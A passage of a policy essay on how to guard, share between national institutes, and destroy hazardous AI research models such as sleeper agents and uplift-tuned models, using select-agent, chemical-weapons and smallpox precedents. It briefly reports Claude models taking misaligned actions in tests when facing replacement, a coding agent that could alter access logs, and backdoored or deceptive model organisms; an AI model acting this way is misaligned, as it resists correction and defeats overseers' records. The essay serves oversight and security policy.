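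A release is easier to define for AI models. It would be any case in which a model acts outside its approved test environment, whether or not it does harm. The 273 biological reports suggest that people will report minor escapes if reporting is routine. They also suggest that an authority needs staff to sort the reports, because 42 of the releases posed little or no risk of exposure.

The Federal Select Agent Program checks compliance through inspections, which may be unannounced. In 2024 it carried out 196 inspections and referred one organisation for investigation for failing to keep proper inventories and records. According to its summary, it issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, taking an average of 19 working days. That would be too slow if inspectors found a frontier model on an unprotected server, so inspectors under an AI treaty should be able to order the model offline on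 the spot.

### How strong the protection should be

The usual scale for protecting model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It defines five security levels by the attackers a laboratory could withstand. Level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs, and SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders. SL5 is for a laboratory that is a top-priority target of the most capable states. A summary with the same title by Irregular, a co-author's company, puts the number of distinct ways to attack at 38.

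Work since then has concentrated on the top level. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (May 2026) published the first revision of a standard for data centres. They argue that such standards have to preserve productivity and be easy to update. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach that level. One of his reasons is that AI models will increasingly help weaker attackers, so a laboratory that doesn't strengthen its security will become less secure.

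RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the scale to know-how. It lists 44 ways to attack it and defines a separate set of five levels. Know-how is harder to guard than weights because some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The custodian of an uplift-tuned model can lock up the dataset and script, but anyone who sat in the project meetings may remember which method worked, so the list of people with access should include them.

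None of this work assigns levels to model organisms or other research models. For the invented institute described earlier, a reasonable allocation might look like this:

| Model | Security level | Storage and connection | Full search and recount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only version of a closed frontier model | At least the developer's own, with SL5 as the aim | Encrypted, with no outside connection | Weekly, and whenever someone with access leaves |
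| Uplift-tuned version of a large open model | SL3 | Encrypted, with a slow outgoing connection; recipe on an offline machine | Monthly |
| Sleeper agents that print a harmless phrase | SL1 | Ordinary server, with a clear label | Yearly |
| AuditBench models | None | Anywhere | None |

Very few institutes could reach SL5 by themselves. Lending a model to an institute with weaker security than the developer's makes theft easier, so an institute that can't match that security should test the model on the developer's machines.

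### Encryption, isolation and the recount

Encryption makes copies of a model easier to count. It scrambles a file so that nobody, including a thief with a stolen backup drive, can use it without the key, which is a secret number. The custodian can therefore concentrate on who holds the keys and which machines have the weights in readable form.

A laboratory can also split the key so that no one person can use it. It generates a random number A as long as the key K, then computes a second number:

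B = K ⊕ A

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two numbers bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. One person keeps A and another keeps B, and combining the two gives back K. Either half alone is random digits. In the earlier illustration, the yearly risk of a leak was about 1% when each of ten people could leak the weights alone. If any two of them had to act together, the risk would be about one in 22,000. The real reduction would be smaller, because a dishonest employee may persuade or trick a colleague into helping.

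Encryption doesn't protect a model while it is running. The chips need readable weights, so an administrator who controls the machine may be able to copy them from its memory. The most dangerous models therefore also need to run in a room with no network connection. Researchers carry prompts in and results out on drives, which someone else checks because a pocket-sized drive can hold a 140-gigabyte model.

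Isolating a model organism also guards against actions by the model itself. A coding agent with administrator rights could alter the access log, which is another reason to keep the log on a separate machine that accepts new entries but refuses changes to old ones. Staff who handle select agents must report any sign of tampering with inventory records, and a laboratory should likewise report any gap in this log.

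At each recount, the custodian compares the declaration, the search results and the access log. Suppose the declaration lists two drives, but the search finds a third copy on a backup server. If the log shows that an administrator made the copy during a routine upgrade, the custodian removes it and records what happened, as the select-agent rules require for any discrepancy. If the log has no entry for the copy, the custodian should report it to the authority as a possible theft.

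### What laboratories say about their own practice

Public statements about hazardous research models, such as OpenAI's uplift-tuned gpt-oss, mostly cover whether the developer released them and don't reveal where the files are or who can copy them. No company or government institute appears to have published custody rules specifically for research models that are misaligned or have had their safeguards removed.

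Developers sometimes still keep the weights of ordinary closed models on researchers' own machines and laptops, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI. The speaker expected them to confine weights increasingly to data centres. A research copy of a closed model may be guarded even less carefully, because nobody plans to sell it. An authority could require a written custody plan as a condition of the permit. Select-agent laboratories already have to submit a security plan when they register and test it with a drill at least once a year.

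### When the parent is public

The select-agent programme exempts germs in their natural environment, so it covers cultured anthrax but not anthrax in a field. The distinction makes sense because it takes skill to find a germ, isolate it and grow it. Guarding the cultures means that even people who work near a laboratory's freezer need that skill to obtain the germ.

A public AI model is much easier to obtain than anthrax from soil, and a stripped copy is nearly as easy to make, so guarding a stripped copy does almost nothing to prevent misuse. Guarding an uplift-tuned version does more, because the tuning takes money and time. The speaker in *Security* left open-weight models out of the talk, calling them "a whole other situation".

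Some custody is useful to other people even when the model is a harmless derivative of a public one. A sleeper agent with a vague file name could end up on a public site, where a programmer might install it as a coding assistant. A clear label and a register entry take little effort and would help prevent this. The register also helps establish whether a misaligned model found in circulation came from a laboratory.

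### What it costs a university group

When the American rules were new, Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents* that they would affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 to implement. At the end of 2024 the programme had 230 registered organisations, about 36% of them academic. Cost may explain part of the gap, but some institutions may have had no great need for the agents.

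Delay can be as serious a problem as expense. The programme approved seven new registrations in 2024, including one applied for in 2019 and another in 2022. Scientists have complained about the burden for years. When the CDC considered which agents to drop from its list, 286 commenters supported removing the cattle disease *Brucella abortus* so that researchers could work on better vaccines and other ways to manage it in livestock. The bacterium is no longer on the list. A treaty body should be just as ready to review its own list, because a model that needed a locked room two years ago may now be weaker than one that anyone can download.

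A university group could spend far more on guarding its models than on making them. If it kept 20 model organisms built on a public parent, the computing would cost about $60 in total, at the earlier estimate of $3 each. A custodian who spent half a day a week on logs, recounts and forms would work about 200 hours a year on them, which would cost $10,000 at an assumed $50 an hour.

Such a group should only have to keep a labelled list with a named owner for each model, and report any model that misbehaves outside its test environment. To work on something more dangerous, it can use a national institute's machines, so that the institute bears most of the cost of the guards, the sealed room and the recounts.

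## How to send a hazardous model to another country's institute

Two institutes in different countries may want to study the same hazardous model. If both test it, they can find out whether their scores differ because of the model or their methods. An institute with a new deception detector also needs deceptive models that somebody else built, since a detector tuned on the institute's own models may detect little deception in others. Other researchers will trust a surprising result more once a second laboratory has reproduced it.

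### What institutes share now

The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. China is not a member. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members changed the name around a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the United Kingdom became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

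The members have run joint testing exercises since the beginning. In a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran shared tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone can download that model, so no institute had to send weights to another.

Members of the network mostly share methods. NAAIMES (2026), its first best-practice document, advises outside evaluators. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises the advice, which covers choosing benchmarks, keeping settings and scoring comparable, getting the best performance out of a model and keeping logs. Canada's institute has separately argued for as much openness as possible about evaluations, but would withhold datasets on weapons and cyberattacks and details of how to defeat safeguards. By that standard, a recipe for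 an uplift-tuned model would also be withheld.

Developers also give institutes access to unreleased models, but in 2026 that access proved unreliable. The British institute did not get to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September. Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models abroad until American officials had tested them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that anyone relying on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The American framework behind these decisions had still not been published in mid-October,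 and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell whether it bars sharing models with foreign governments.

None of these accounts mentions a transfer of weights. No institute appears to have announced sending a hazardous research model to another country's institute, so the rules below come from older fields.

### The chemical and select-agent rules

Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a state may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member of the convention, and only for the same four purposes for which it may make or hold them. The recipient may not pass them on to a third state. Both governments must notify the treaty body at least 30 days before the transfer. Within 90 days of the end of each year, every state must also declare the quantity, recipient and purpose of each transfer it made or received.

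The Chemical Weapons Convention makes an exception for saxitoxin, a shellfish poison. When 5 milligrams or less is sent for medical or diagnostic purposes, the governments can notify the treaty body as late as the time of the transfer. This removes the wait but keeps the record complete. An AI treaty could make a similar exception for a sleeper agent that prints a harmless phrase. Models have no equivalent of a quantity in milligrams, so the exception would depend on the planted behaviour and the parent model.

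The ban on onward transfer would need more drafting for AI. If the recipient trains a new model from the one it received, the ban should cover the new model too, and any training data the borrowed model generated. The ban would also affect joint exercises, because a member that wanted the other nine in the network to test a model would have to send all nine copies itself, with a pair of notices for each. If ten people could copy the weights at each of the ten sites, the yearly chance of a leak in the earlier illustration would rise from about 1% to about 10%.

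The chemical rules require notice but not permission. The American select-agent programme requires permission, through APHIS/CDC Form 2, for transfers within the United States and imports into it. The receiving laboratory must hold a registration that covers the agent. The approval lasts 30 days and lapses at once if the facts it was based on change. The recipient must complete the form within two business days of delivery, and must report the package if it is more than 48 hours late. An AI treaty could require notice for most transfers and permission for the riskiest, such as an uplift-tuned version of a closed model. The automatic lapse would suit AI well, because a recipient's security can change within hours.

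### American law on exporting weights

The United States wrote an export control for model weights in January 2025 and removed it in November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created it as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, under the classification 4E091. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* sets out what it covered:

- Exporters needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model to any country if training had used at least 10²⁶ operations, with fine-tuning counted in the total.
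- Published weights were exempt.
- A closed model developed from published weights was exempt too, unless the extra training exceeded 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher.

BIS did not believe that any model had yet reached the threshold. The control would have had odd results for research models. A model trained to promote a bank would have needed a licence for every destination if its parent was a closed model above the threshold. OpenAI's uplift-tuned gpt-oss probably would not have needed one, because OpenAI had published its parent model, and 10²⁵ operations of extra training would cost about $7 million at the earlier rental price.

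In May 2025 BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce had only stopped enforcing the rule, and that it should have submitted even that decision to Congress. In July 2026, Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* warned that Commerce could start enforcing the weights control again without notice. A new rule ended that possibility on 19 November by deleting the classification, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the new rule also deleted the clause extending the control to models trained abroad on American chips.

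The United States therefore no longer has a standing export control written for model weights. It still has broad powers over exports, and in June 2026 it used them without warning. A Commerce Department letter told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order covered the company's own foreign employees, and that Anthropic had to switch both models off for every customer to comply. Two weeks later, a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners", according to Mondaq, and access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July. The government never published either letter.

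Restrictions may arrive by private letter, so an institute can't check a planned transfer against a public list. If the model or its parent is American, both institutes should get a written answer from the US Commerce Department before they commit to a study. They would also have to ask their own governments, because other countries' export laws could apply. A treaty could require its members either to license any transfer that meets its conditions or to explain a refusal within a fixed time.

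### The file, the recipe, a connection or a visit

Sending the file is only one way to share a model, and usually the riskiest.

| Option | What the partner ends up with | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the file | A full copy that it can run and alter | Tests the host can't run itself | Creates another site to guard |
| Send the recipe | The means to rebuild the model from its parent | Checking whether a result repeats | Nobody can take it back |
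| Remote access | Answers and scores | Joint testing and most audits | The host can watch the tests or cut them off |
| Visiting researchers | Results and what they remember | Work on closed frontier models | Slow, and nationality rules may block it |

Sending the training recipe is better for replication than sending the model file. A partner that runs the same copy can confirm the measurements, but it must repeat the training to learn whether the training produces the trait. The rebuilt model needs its own declaration. The recipe is less suitable for comparing detectors, because a rebuilt model may differ from the first, and a difference in scores could come from either the model or the detector. Sending the recipe is dangerous for an uplift-tuned model with a public parent. The chemical transfer rules cover chemicals but not the methods for making them, so a treaty that borrowed them unchanged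 would not cover recipes.

Remote access works best for experiments that need only the model's answers. Tools that read the model's internal activity are harder to use remotely because they need more data. If a model represents each token with 8,192 numbers at each layer, the activity at a single layer takes up about 16 kilobytes per token, so the one-megabit connection suggested earlier would carry about eight tokens' worth per second. The host should instead run the partner's tool on its own machines and send back the scores.

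The partner also has to trust that the host has connected it to the right model, because it can't read the file to hash it. It could use Nikolić and colleagues' prompt test to compare the model's answers with those of the declared parent, but that test misses some derivatives. An inspector on site could confirm the model's identity by hashing the file before the session.

According to AISI, France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to start with light tests and go further only if they find a signal. Under the same approach, a partner institute would start with remote access to the hazardous model and ask for the weights only if it could show what it could not learn through remote access. Visits would be the step in between. They suit a closed frontier model well because the researchers leave without the weights, though they may remember a training method.

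### Whether remote access is a transfer

The chemical convention offers no guidance on remote access, because nobody can use a nerve agent remotely. American export law has moved towards treating some kinds of access as exports. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre that will provide computing power equal to more than about 760 H100 chips to companies based in China and other listed places. A sealed room with 32 H100s would be far below that threshold. The rule also concerns access to chips, not to a particular model. WilmerHale says it is unclear whether BIS has the legal authority for all of this.

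The June letter to Anthropic restricted foreigners' use of two models, even though no customer received the weights. It also applied to foreigners in the United States. Under that approach, both remote access and a visit could require a licence.

A treaty could classify most cases by what the partner would still have if the host cut the connection. Access counts as a transfer if the partner could have downloaded the weights, or an adapter it trained on the host's machines. If the partner would have only a set of answers, it doesn't count, with two exceptions.

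One exception is a partner that collects answers in bulk. Ten million tokens is as much text as the earlier fine-tuning example used, and the partner could train its own model on it. Collecting that much takes a little over two days at 50 tokens a second, so the host should cap the total and keep a log. The other exception is for uplift-tuned and safeguard-stripped models, whose answers may themselves be dangerous. Giving a weapons programme an account on such a model would help it about as much as sending it the weights. Both governments should therefore notify the treaty body of access to these models, even when the weights stay in the host country.

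### Countries outside the treaty

The chemical convention forbids members to transfer Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members, or to make, hold or use them outside the territory of member states. If an AI treaty adopted the same rules, an institute could not keep a prohibited model on a rented server in a non-member country, and it would have to check where its cloud provider stores backups. It also could not publish the weights, because people in non-member countries could download them.

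An AI treaty should decide which countries may receive a model, because its membership may differ from that of the institutes' network. The treaty might include China, which is outside the network, and might lack some countries that are in it. A strict ban on transfers to non-members would exclude researchers who may be good at finding hidden goals, and whose government may have stayed out for reasons unrelated to them. The treaty could admit these researchers as visitors to a permitted facility and let them use harmless model organisms freely. Remote access to the dangerous models should count as a transfer for non-members. Otherwise, a state could stay outside the treaty, avoid its inspections and still use everything its members had built.

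### One transfer from request to receipt

Suppose a partner institute wants the uplift-tuned model from the earlier invented example, a version of a large open model. The institute has a new detector that looks for dangerous biology knowledge in a model's internal activity. The detector is classified, so the host can't run it and the institute's staff can't bring it when they visit. This is one of the few good reasons to send the model file. The dates and procedures in this example are also invented.

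On 1 February 2027 the partner sends a request that gives the model's hash, the research question, the reason remote access isn't enough, the room that will hold the model and the names of the people who will be able to copy it. The host's national authority confirms that the partner's country belongs to the treaty and that the room meets the security level the host's permit requires. The partner does not request the training data or script, which stay where they are.

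On 15 February both governments notify the treaty body, so the model can leave on 17 March at the earliest. They use the wait to obtain any export licences. Meanwhile a machine in the partner's locked room creates a pair of keys. The public key can only encrypt files, and the partner sends it to the host. The private key, which decrypts them, never leaves the room. The two custodians read out the public key's hash on a video call to make sure nobody has substituted a different key.

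Sending the model over the host's slow outgoing connection would take about 13 days, so the custodian encrypts it onto a drive. A colleague confirms that the drive holds nothing else, and a courier delivers it. A thief who took the drive could not read the file, but the host should still report the loss, because the thief could keep the file and steal the private key later.

The drive arrives on 19 March. The partner copies the file into the locked room, decrypts it and compares its hash with the one the treaty body has held since the model was declared. It also asks the model a short set of agreed questions to check that the declaration is accurate. It then wipes the drive and signs a receipt within two business days. The treaty body adds the new location to the model's entry, with the same end date as the original, 30 June 2027. If the drive were 48 hours late, the partner would have to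 tell both governments and the treaty body.

Both countries list the transfer in their yearly reports, due by 30 March 2028. Two sites now hold the model, and inspectors have to visit both.

### Models that someone has declared safe

Most transfers would probably involve models that the sender considers harmless, often because it has trained the fault away. The sender can be wrong, as the US Army was with anthrax. Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, irradiated anthrax spores to kill them and sent them to other laboratories. On 22 May 2015 a commercial laboratory told the Pentagon that it had received live spores, according to Defense One's *You're Safe-ish from Anthrax, For Now* (2015). Nine days later the US government told the World Health Organization, in *Information Sharing on Inadvertent Shipment of Live Bacillus anthracis (anthrax) to Labs* (2015), that the samples might also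 have gone overseas.

A Pentagon review found that the radiation had not killed all the spores and that later tests had missed the survivors, as CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors* reported. Staff appeared to have followed their protocols, but the protocols were deficient. More than half of the batches in the laboratory's inventory tested positive for live anthrax, according to U.S. Forces Korea's *Work Vows DoD’s Live Anthrax Incident ‘Will Never Happen Again’* (2015).

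Survivors are easy to miss when a test examines only a small part of a sample. If *k* live spores remain and the test uses a fraction *f* of the liquid, the chance of missing them all is:

(1 − *f*)ᵏ

For example, if there are ten survivors and the test uses 5% of the liquid, it will miss all of them about 60% of the time. Tests of a repaired model have the same weakness. After Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o model on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, it still misbehaved in about 0.04% of its answers to ordinary questions. A recipient that asked it 1,000 such questions would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no misbehaviour. The model misbehaved about ten times as often when asked to answer in Python format, but a recipient would know to try that only if the sender had described the original training data.

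A repaired model should therefore be sent under the same rules as the unrepaired one, with a record of its full lineage, until the recipient has run its own tests. Senders should also record who receives the models they think are harmless. The July 2015 review counted 86 laboratories that had received Dugway's samples, but the US Army's later investigation counted 194, in all 50 states and nine foreign countries, over 12 years. If a model turns out to have a dangerous trigger, the sender needs a complete list of recipients to warn them all.

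## How to end a study: keeping, time limits and destruction

In the invented example, the declaration of the uplift-tuned model ends on 30 June 2027. By then the institute and the foreign institute that borrowed a copy must each decide what to do with the model. Each can destroy its copy, apply to renew the study, move the copy to an archive that very few people can open, or release it to everyone. None of the AI laws and drafts described so far has a rule for this choice, so applying older deadlines to models is an inference.

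Renewing a study or archiving its model leaves the other choices open, but releasing the model can't be undone. Deletion is often reversible, because somebody can train the same model again.

### Deadlines for germs and toxins

The American select-agent rules set time limits for laboratories that hold a dangerous germ or toxin without being registered for it. The table lists these limits, taken from eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, beside the closest comparable case for an AI model.

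| Why the laboratory has the agent | American limit | Similar case with a model |
|---|---|---|
| It turned up in a patient's sample | 7 days after identification, or 30 for botulinum toxin and some staphylococcal toxins | A model that turned out dangerous by accident |
| Somebody sent it to test the laboratory's competence | 90 days after it arrives | A copy lent for an auditing exercise |
| It is part of an authorised trial of a new product | The exemption ends when the authorisation does | A study whose permit has run out |
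| The laboratory is helping in a public health emergency | 30 days, with one extension of 30 | Urgent tests after an incident |

In the first two cases, the laboratory must destroy the agent on site or transfer it to a registered laboratory before the deadline. Until then, it must secure the agent and report any theft or loss.

Seven days is a reasonable time for a laboratory to delete a broadly misaligned model after finding that it has made one by accident. But its researchers may be the best people to study what went wrong, so they should be able to store the model securely and apply for a permit within that week instead. The 90-day limit suits borrowed copies well, because the borrower knows from the first day why it has them.

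Article II of the Biological Weapons Convention required members to destroy their existing biological weapons, or divert them to peaceful purposes, by 26 December 1975, nine months after the convention entered into force. An AI treaty would need a similar period for prohibited models that already exist. Deleting a file takes minutes, so laboratories would spend nearly all of that period searching old servers and accounts for the files.

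### Smallpox and the date that keeps moving

The World Health Organization (WHO) first planned to destroy the last two stocks of smallpox virus in 1993, according to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*. Both still exist, one in Atlanta and the other near Novosibirsk.

The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, resolved in 1996 and again in 1999 that the smallpox virus stocks should be destroyed. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2003), the 1999 resolution also let the two laboratories keep them until 2002 at the latest, and a later resolution extended that deadline. In 2011 the Assembly reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed and said that members needed to agree on a date once crucial research allowed it. Its latest position, from 2024, endorses keeping the virus. The next review is due in 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola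 Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

Research gave members a reason to wait each time. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) reports that in 2018 most of the organisation's advisory committee thought work on safer vaccines no longer required live virus beyond the studies already approved. The committee was divided on diagnostic tests. Most thought antiviral drugs still required live virus, although American regulators had approved the first smallpox drug, tecovirimat, two months earlier. They wanted another drug that worked differently. Russia approved a drug called NIOCH-14 in 2022, and in late 2024 the committee advised continuing to develop more, as WHO reported to the 2025 Assembly.

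There may be a good reason for that advice, since the virus that causes mpox, a related disease, had become resistant to tecovirimat in rare cases where patients needed long treatment. But the search for better drugs has no natural end. A safety laboratory could likewise argue for keeping a deceptive model, because there will always be another detector to test. An application to renew should therefore name a question that the first study left open and the experiment that would answer it.

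The default outcome of a disagreement also matters. The Assembly wanted consensus on a date for destroying the virus, so the laboratories kept it for as long as members disagreed. An AI treaty could instead make deletion automatic on the end date unless the authority approves a renewal.

By 2016 scientists could create the smallpox virus from public information with common laboratory procedures. That year a team reported to the advisory committee that it had made horsepox, a related virus, from scratch. Destroying the two stocks would no longer rule out the return of smallpox. The case for keeping them is also weaker, because a government that urgently needed live virus could probably make it. WHO responded by tightening its rules on the information and materials needed to rebuild the virus. Only the two repositories may hold more than 20% of its genome, and nobody may try to produce live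 virus from its DNA. An equivalent rule for AI would limit who may keep the dataset and script used to make an uplift-tuned model after the model has been destroyed.

### The toxin the CIA kept

President Nixon ordered the destruction of American biological weapons in November 1969 and extended the order to toxins in February 1970. On 20 May 1975 the CIA found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom in a little-used vault. *Statement by W. E. Colby Director of Central Intelligence* (Colby 1975), delivered to the Senate, explains how the toxins had escaped destruction.

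The Army had held the CIA's stock at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The head of the CIA branch responsible had some of the toxin moved to a CIA laboratory. He said later that isolating it had been so costly and difficult that destroying it made no sense, particularly as there would be no future source. His chief then told him to have Fort Detrick destroy the CIA's materials. He passed on the instruction but left out the toxin, and he told no superior that he had kept it. Nathan Gordon, the chemist in charge of the toxin in 1970, maintained that he had never been ordered to destroy it, according to Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons*.

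Everyone familiar with the project believed that the CIA's toxin was gone, but nobody could find a record to confirm it. In the Church Committee hearings, published as *Intelligence Activities* (1976), Senator Frank Church said that the CIA had kept the poisons for five years after the United States made an international commitment against such stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention can't be that commitment, since states signed it only in 1972 and its nine-month deadline for destroying stocks had not passed when the toxin was found. The CIA had, however, broken the President's orders by keeping the toxin.

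Church also asked why no Defense Department inventory listed the 11 grams. Robert Andrews, a department lawyer, pointed out that the order covering toxins came on 14 February 1970 and the inventory apparently followed on 17 February, according to the Church Committee transcript. Anyone who wants to keep something can move it between the order and the inventory. Moving a model takes minutes, so an authority that ends a study should freeze copying and record the hash of every copy before it announces the decision.

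The CIA case suggests two other precautions. An order to destroy should list every known copy and require a signed reply for each, because an instruction sent to the main site won't reach a copy that somebody has moved. Staff also need a safe way to report concerns. The toxin came to light after a CIA officer who wasn't directly involved answered Colby's repeated requests to report questionable past activities.

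Anyone who has made a research model will recognize the branch chief's motive. Laboratories are most tempted to keep the models they couldn't replace. Those models are often built on a secret parent model, so a thief couldn't make them independently.

### What deletion achieves

Take the model trained on 10 million tokens of deceptive conversation, which needed 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. An H100 chip can do at most 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. If training reaches 35% of that speed, repeating the run takes:

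(4.2 × 10¹⁸) ÷ (0.35 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 12,100 seconds, or about 3.4 hours

At $2.50 an hour, that costs a little over $8. The earlier estimate of 1.2 chip-hours and $3 came from MIRI's figures, which assume a faster chip. One H100 doesn't have enough memory for a 140-gigabyte model, so a laboratory would split the work across several chips. Eight would finish in about 25 minutes. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so eight would cost around $250,000, though few people would need to buy them.

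If the parent model is public and the training data and script survive, someone can recreate a deleted model for about $8. Deletion therefore prevents accidents with that particular file, such as a colleague installing it by mistake, and does almost nothing else.

Deletion achieves more when the training data are hard to replace. If experts wrote the 40,000 specialist questions behind the institute's uplift-tuned model, at 15 minutes each and $100 an hour, replacing them would take 10,000 hours and cost $1 million. The dataset would then need to be destroyed or locked away along with the weights, because anyone who had it could retrain the model for a few dollars of computing. If a model wrote the questions, replacing them would take only days.

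Deleting a derivative sets an outsider back most when its parent model is secret, because the outsider would have to train a parent first. Training the 70-billion-parameter parent from the earlier example again would take 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about five million chip-hours at the same speed, and cost roughly $13 million. A frontier parent would cost far more. The MIRI draft would also prohibit a new run of that size. The developer, however, still has the parent and can remake any derivative in an afternoon. Deletion therefore protects against thieves much better than it restrains the developer. It is most useful when a borrower deletes its copy, because one fewer site then holds a model with the parent's abilities.

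### What a laboratory can prove

When a laboratory kills a germ, the select-agent rules generally require a validated method and a test for survivors before the material is free of controls. An erased drive can pass a similar test, but drives are easy to erase badly. Solid-state drives spread new data across their chips to avoid wearing out any one part, so overwriting a file usually leaves the old version in place for a while. They also have spare capacity, often 7% or more, that the computer can't reach. On a 10-terabyte drive, 7% could hold five copies of a 140-gigabyte model.

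An inspector can test the part of the drive that the computer does reach. The inspector fills it with random data, which can't be compressed, and later asks for blocks chosen at random. If the laboratory secretly kept a model that takes up a fraction *f* of the space, it had to throw away that share of the random data. Its chance of answering *k* requests correctly is about:

(1 − *f*)ᵏ

To check that a model has been deleted, an inspector can fill the drive with random data and then request randomly chosen pieces of it. A 140-gigabyte model takes up 1.4% of a 10-terabyte drive, so after 500 requests the chance that a lab could still be hiding it there is less than one in a thousand. Filling the drive takes just under three hours at a gigabyte a second. The test fails if the drive can fetch the missing data from somewhere else, and it doesn't check the drive's spare capacity. For a dangerous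 model, the inspector should watch someone shred the drive instead.

Destroying the encryption key is quicker. If a laboratory has only ever stored a model in encrypted form, erasing the key makes every copy of the file useless, including forgotten backups. A computer testing a billion billion keys a second would need about 10⁵¹ years to try every 256-bit key. If two people each hold half the key, either can make the model unreadable by destroying their half, provided no other copy of it exists. Destroying the key does not affect readable weights copied while the model was running.

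Witnesses can confirm that a destruction took place. In January 2014 South Africa destroyed its stored fragments of smallpox DNA in front of WHO biosafety staff, a member of the advisory committee and others. The vials found in Maryland later that year were also destroyed in front of witnesses, after scientists had sequenced the full genome of the virus in the six that contained it and found a previously unknown strain. Scientists still have the genetic information, roughly as a laboratory that deletes a model but keeps its recipe still has the information used to make it.

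American regulators have already ordered companies to delete models, though for a different reason. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required several firms to give up models built with data that they had collected or used improperly:

- In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum had to delete facial recognition models developed with its users' pictures, and confirm it in a sworn statement.
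- In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' consent.
- In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete images from its facial recognition system and anything developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same.

These orders cover both data and models, which makes rebuilding harder, and the Rite Aid order extends to copies the company had passed on. An AI authority should copy both features. But the FTC wanted to stop companies profiting from data they shouldn't have used, and a leftover copy on an old laptop hardly affects that goal. It matters a great deal if the copy is of an uplift-tuned model, so a sworn statement alone would be too weak for the most dangerous files.

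No method can prove that every copy of a model has been destroyed. Missing chemicals can be detected because the remaining stock is smaller than it should be, but copying a file leaves the original in place. An inspector can confirm that particular drives are blank, that an encryption key has been deleted and that the access log has no unexplained entries, but the laboratory could still have a copy in another building.

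Deletion also can't undo a theft that has already happened. In the earlier illustration, ten people with access gave a yearly leak risk of about 1%, so after three years the chance that at least one of them has leaked the model is about 3%. Destroying the model then keeps that chance from rising but doesn't lower it.

### Reasons to keep a model

Storage is cheap enough that laboratories rarely need to delete anything to save space. Even full copies of all 56 AuditBench models, at 140 gigabytes each, would fit on one 10-terabyte drive.

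The usual scientific reason to keep these models is replication, since a group that disputes a measurement needs the original model and not a rebuilt one. Another is testing detectors, since a detector built in 2029 can be compared fairly with one from 2027 only if both are tested on the same models. The final models and the checkpoints from around the point where the trait appeared would usually be enough for that, so a laboratory doesn't need to keep all 560 checkpoints.

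A model that has escaped or harmed somebody is evidence. Investigators may need to run it again to learn whether it acted on a planted trait or on something that nobody intended, and they can't do that if the laboratory has deleted it. The duty to delete should stop as soon as anyone reports an incident, and the model should stay in secure storage until the investigation closes.

Anthropic has made the most prominent promise to keep models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model deployed for "significant internal use" from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons. Some users value particular old models, and researchers can still learn from them. Some Claude models had taken misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no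 other way to object. Most speculatively, retirement might affect morally important experiences or preferences that models have.

Anthropic also said it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but it did not promise to act on those preferences. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process, which the company then developed. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

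Anthropic's commitment to keep models doesn't mention research models. A deceptive model that three people used for a month has not been publicly released and, on an ordinary reading, is not in significant internal use. A helpful-only model that staff rely on every day to write training data might well be covered, and it would be among the most dangerous models the company has. Anthropic could then be ordered to destroy a model it has promised to keep, so a treaty should make clear that the order overrides the promise.

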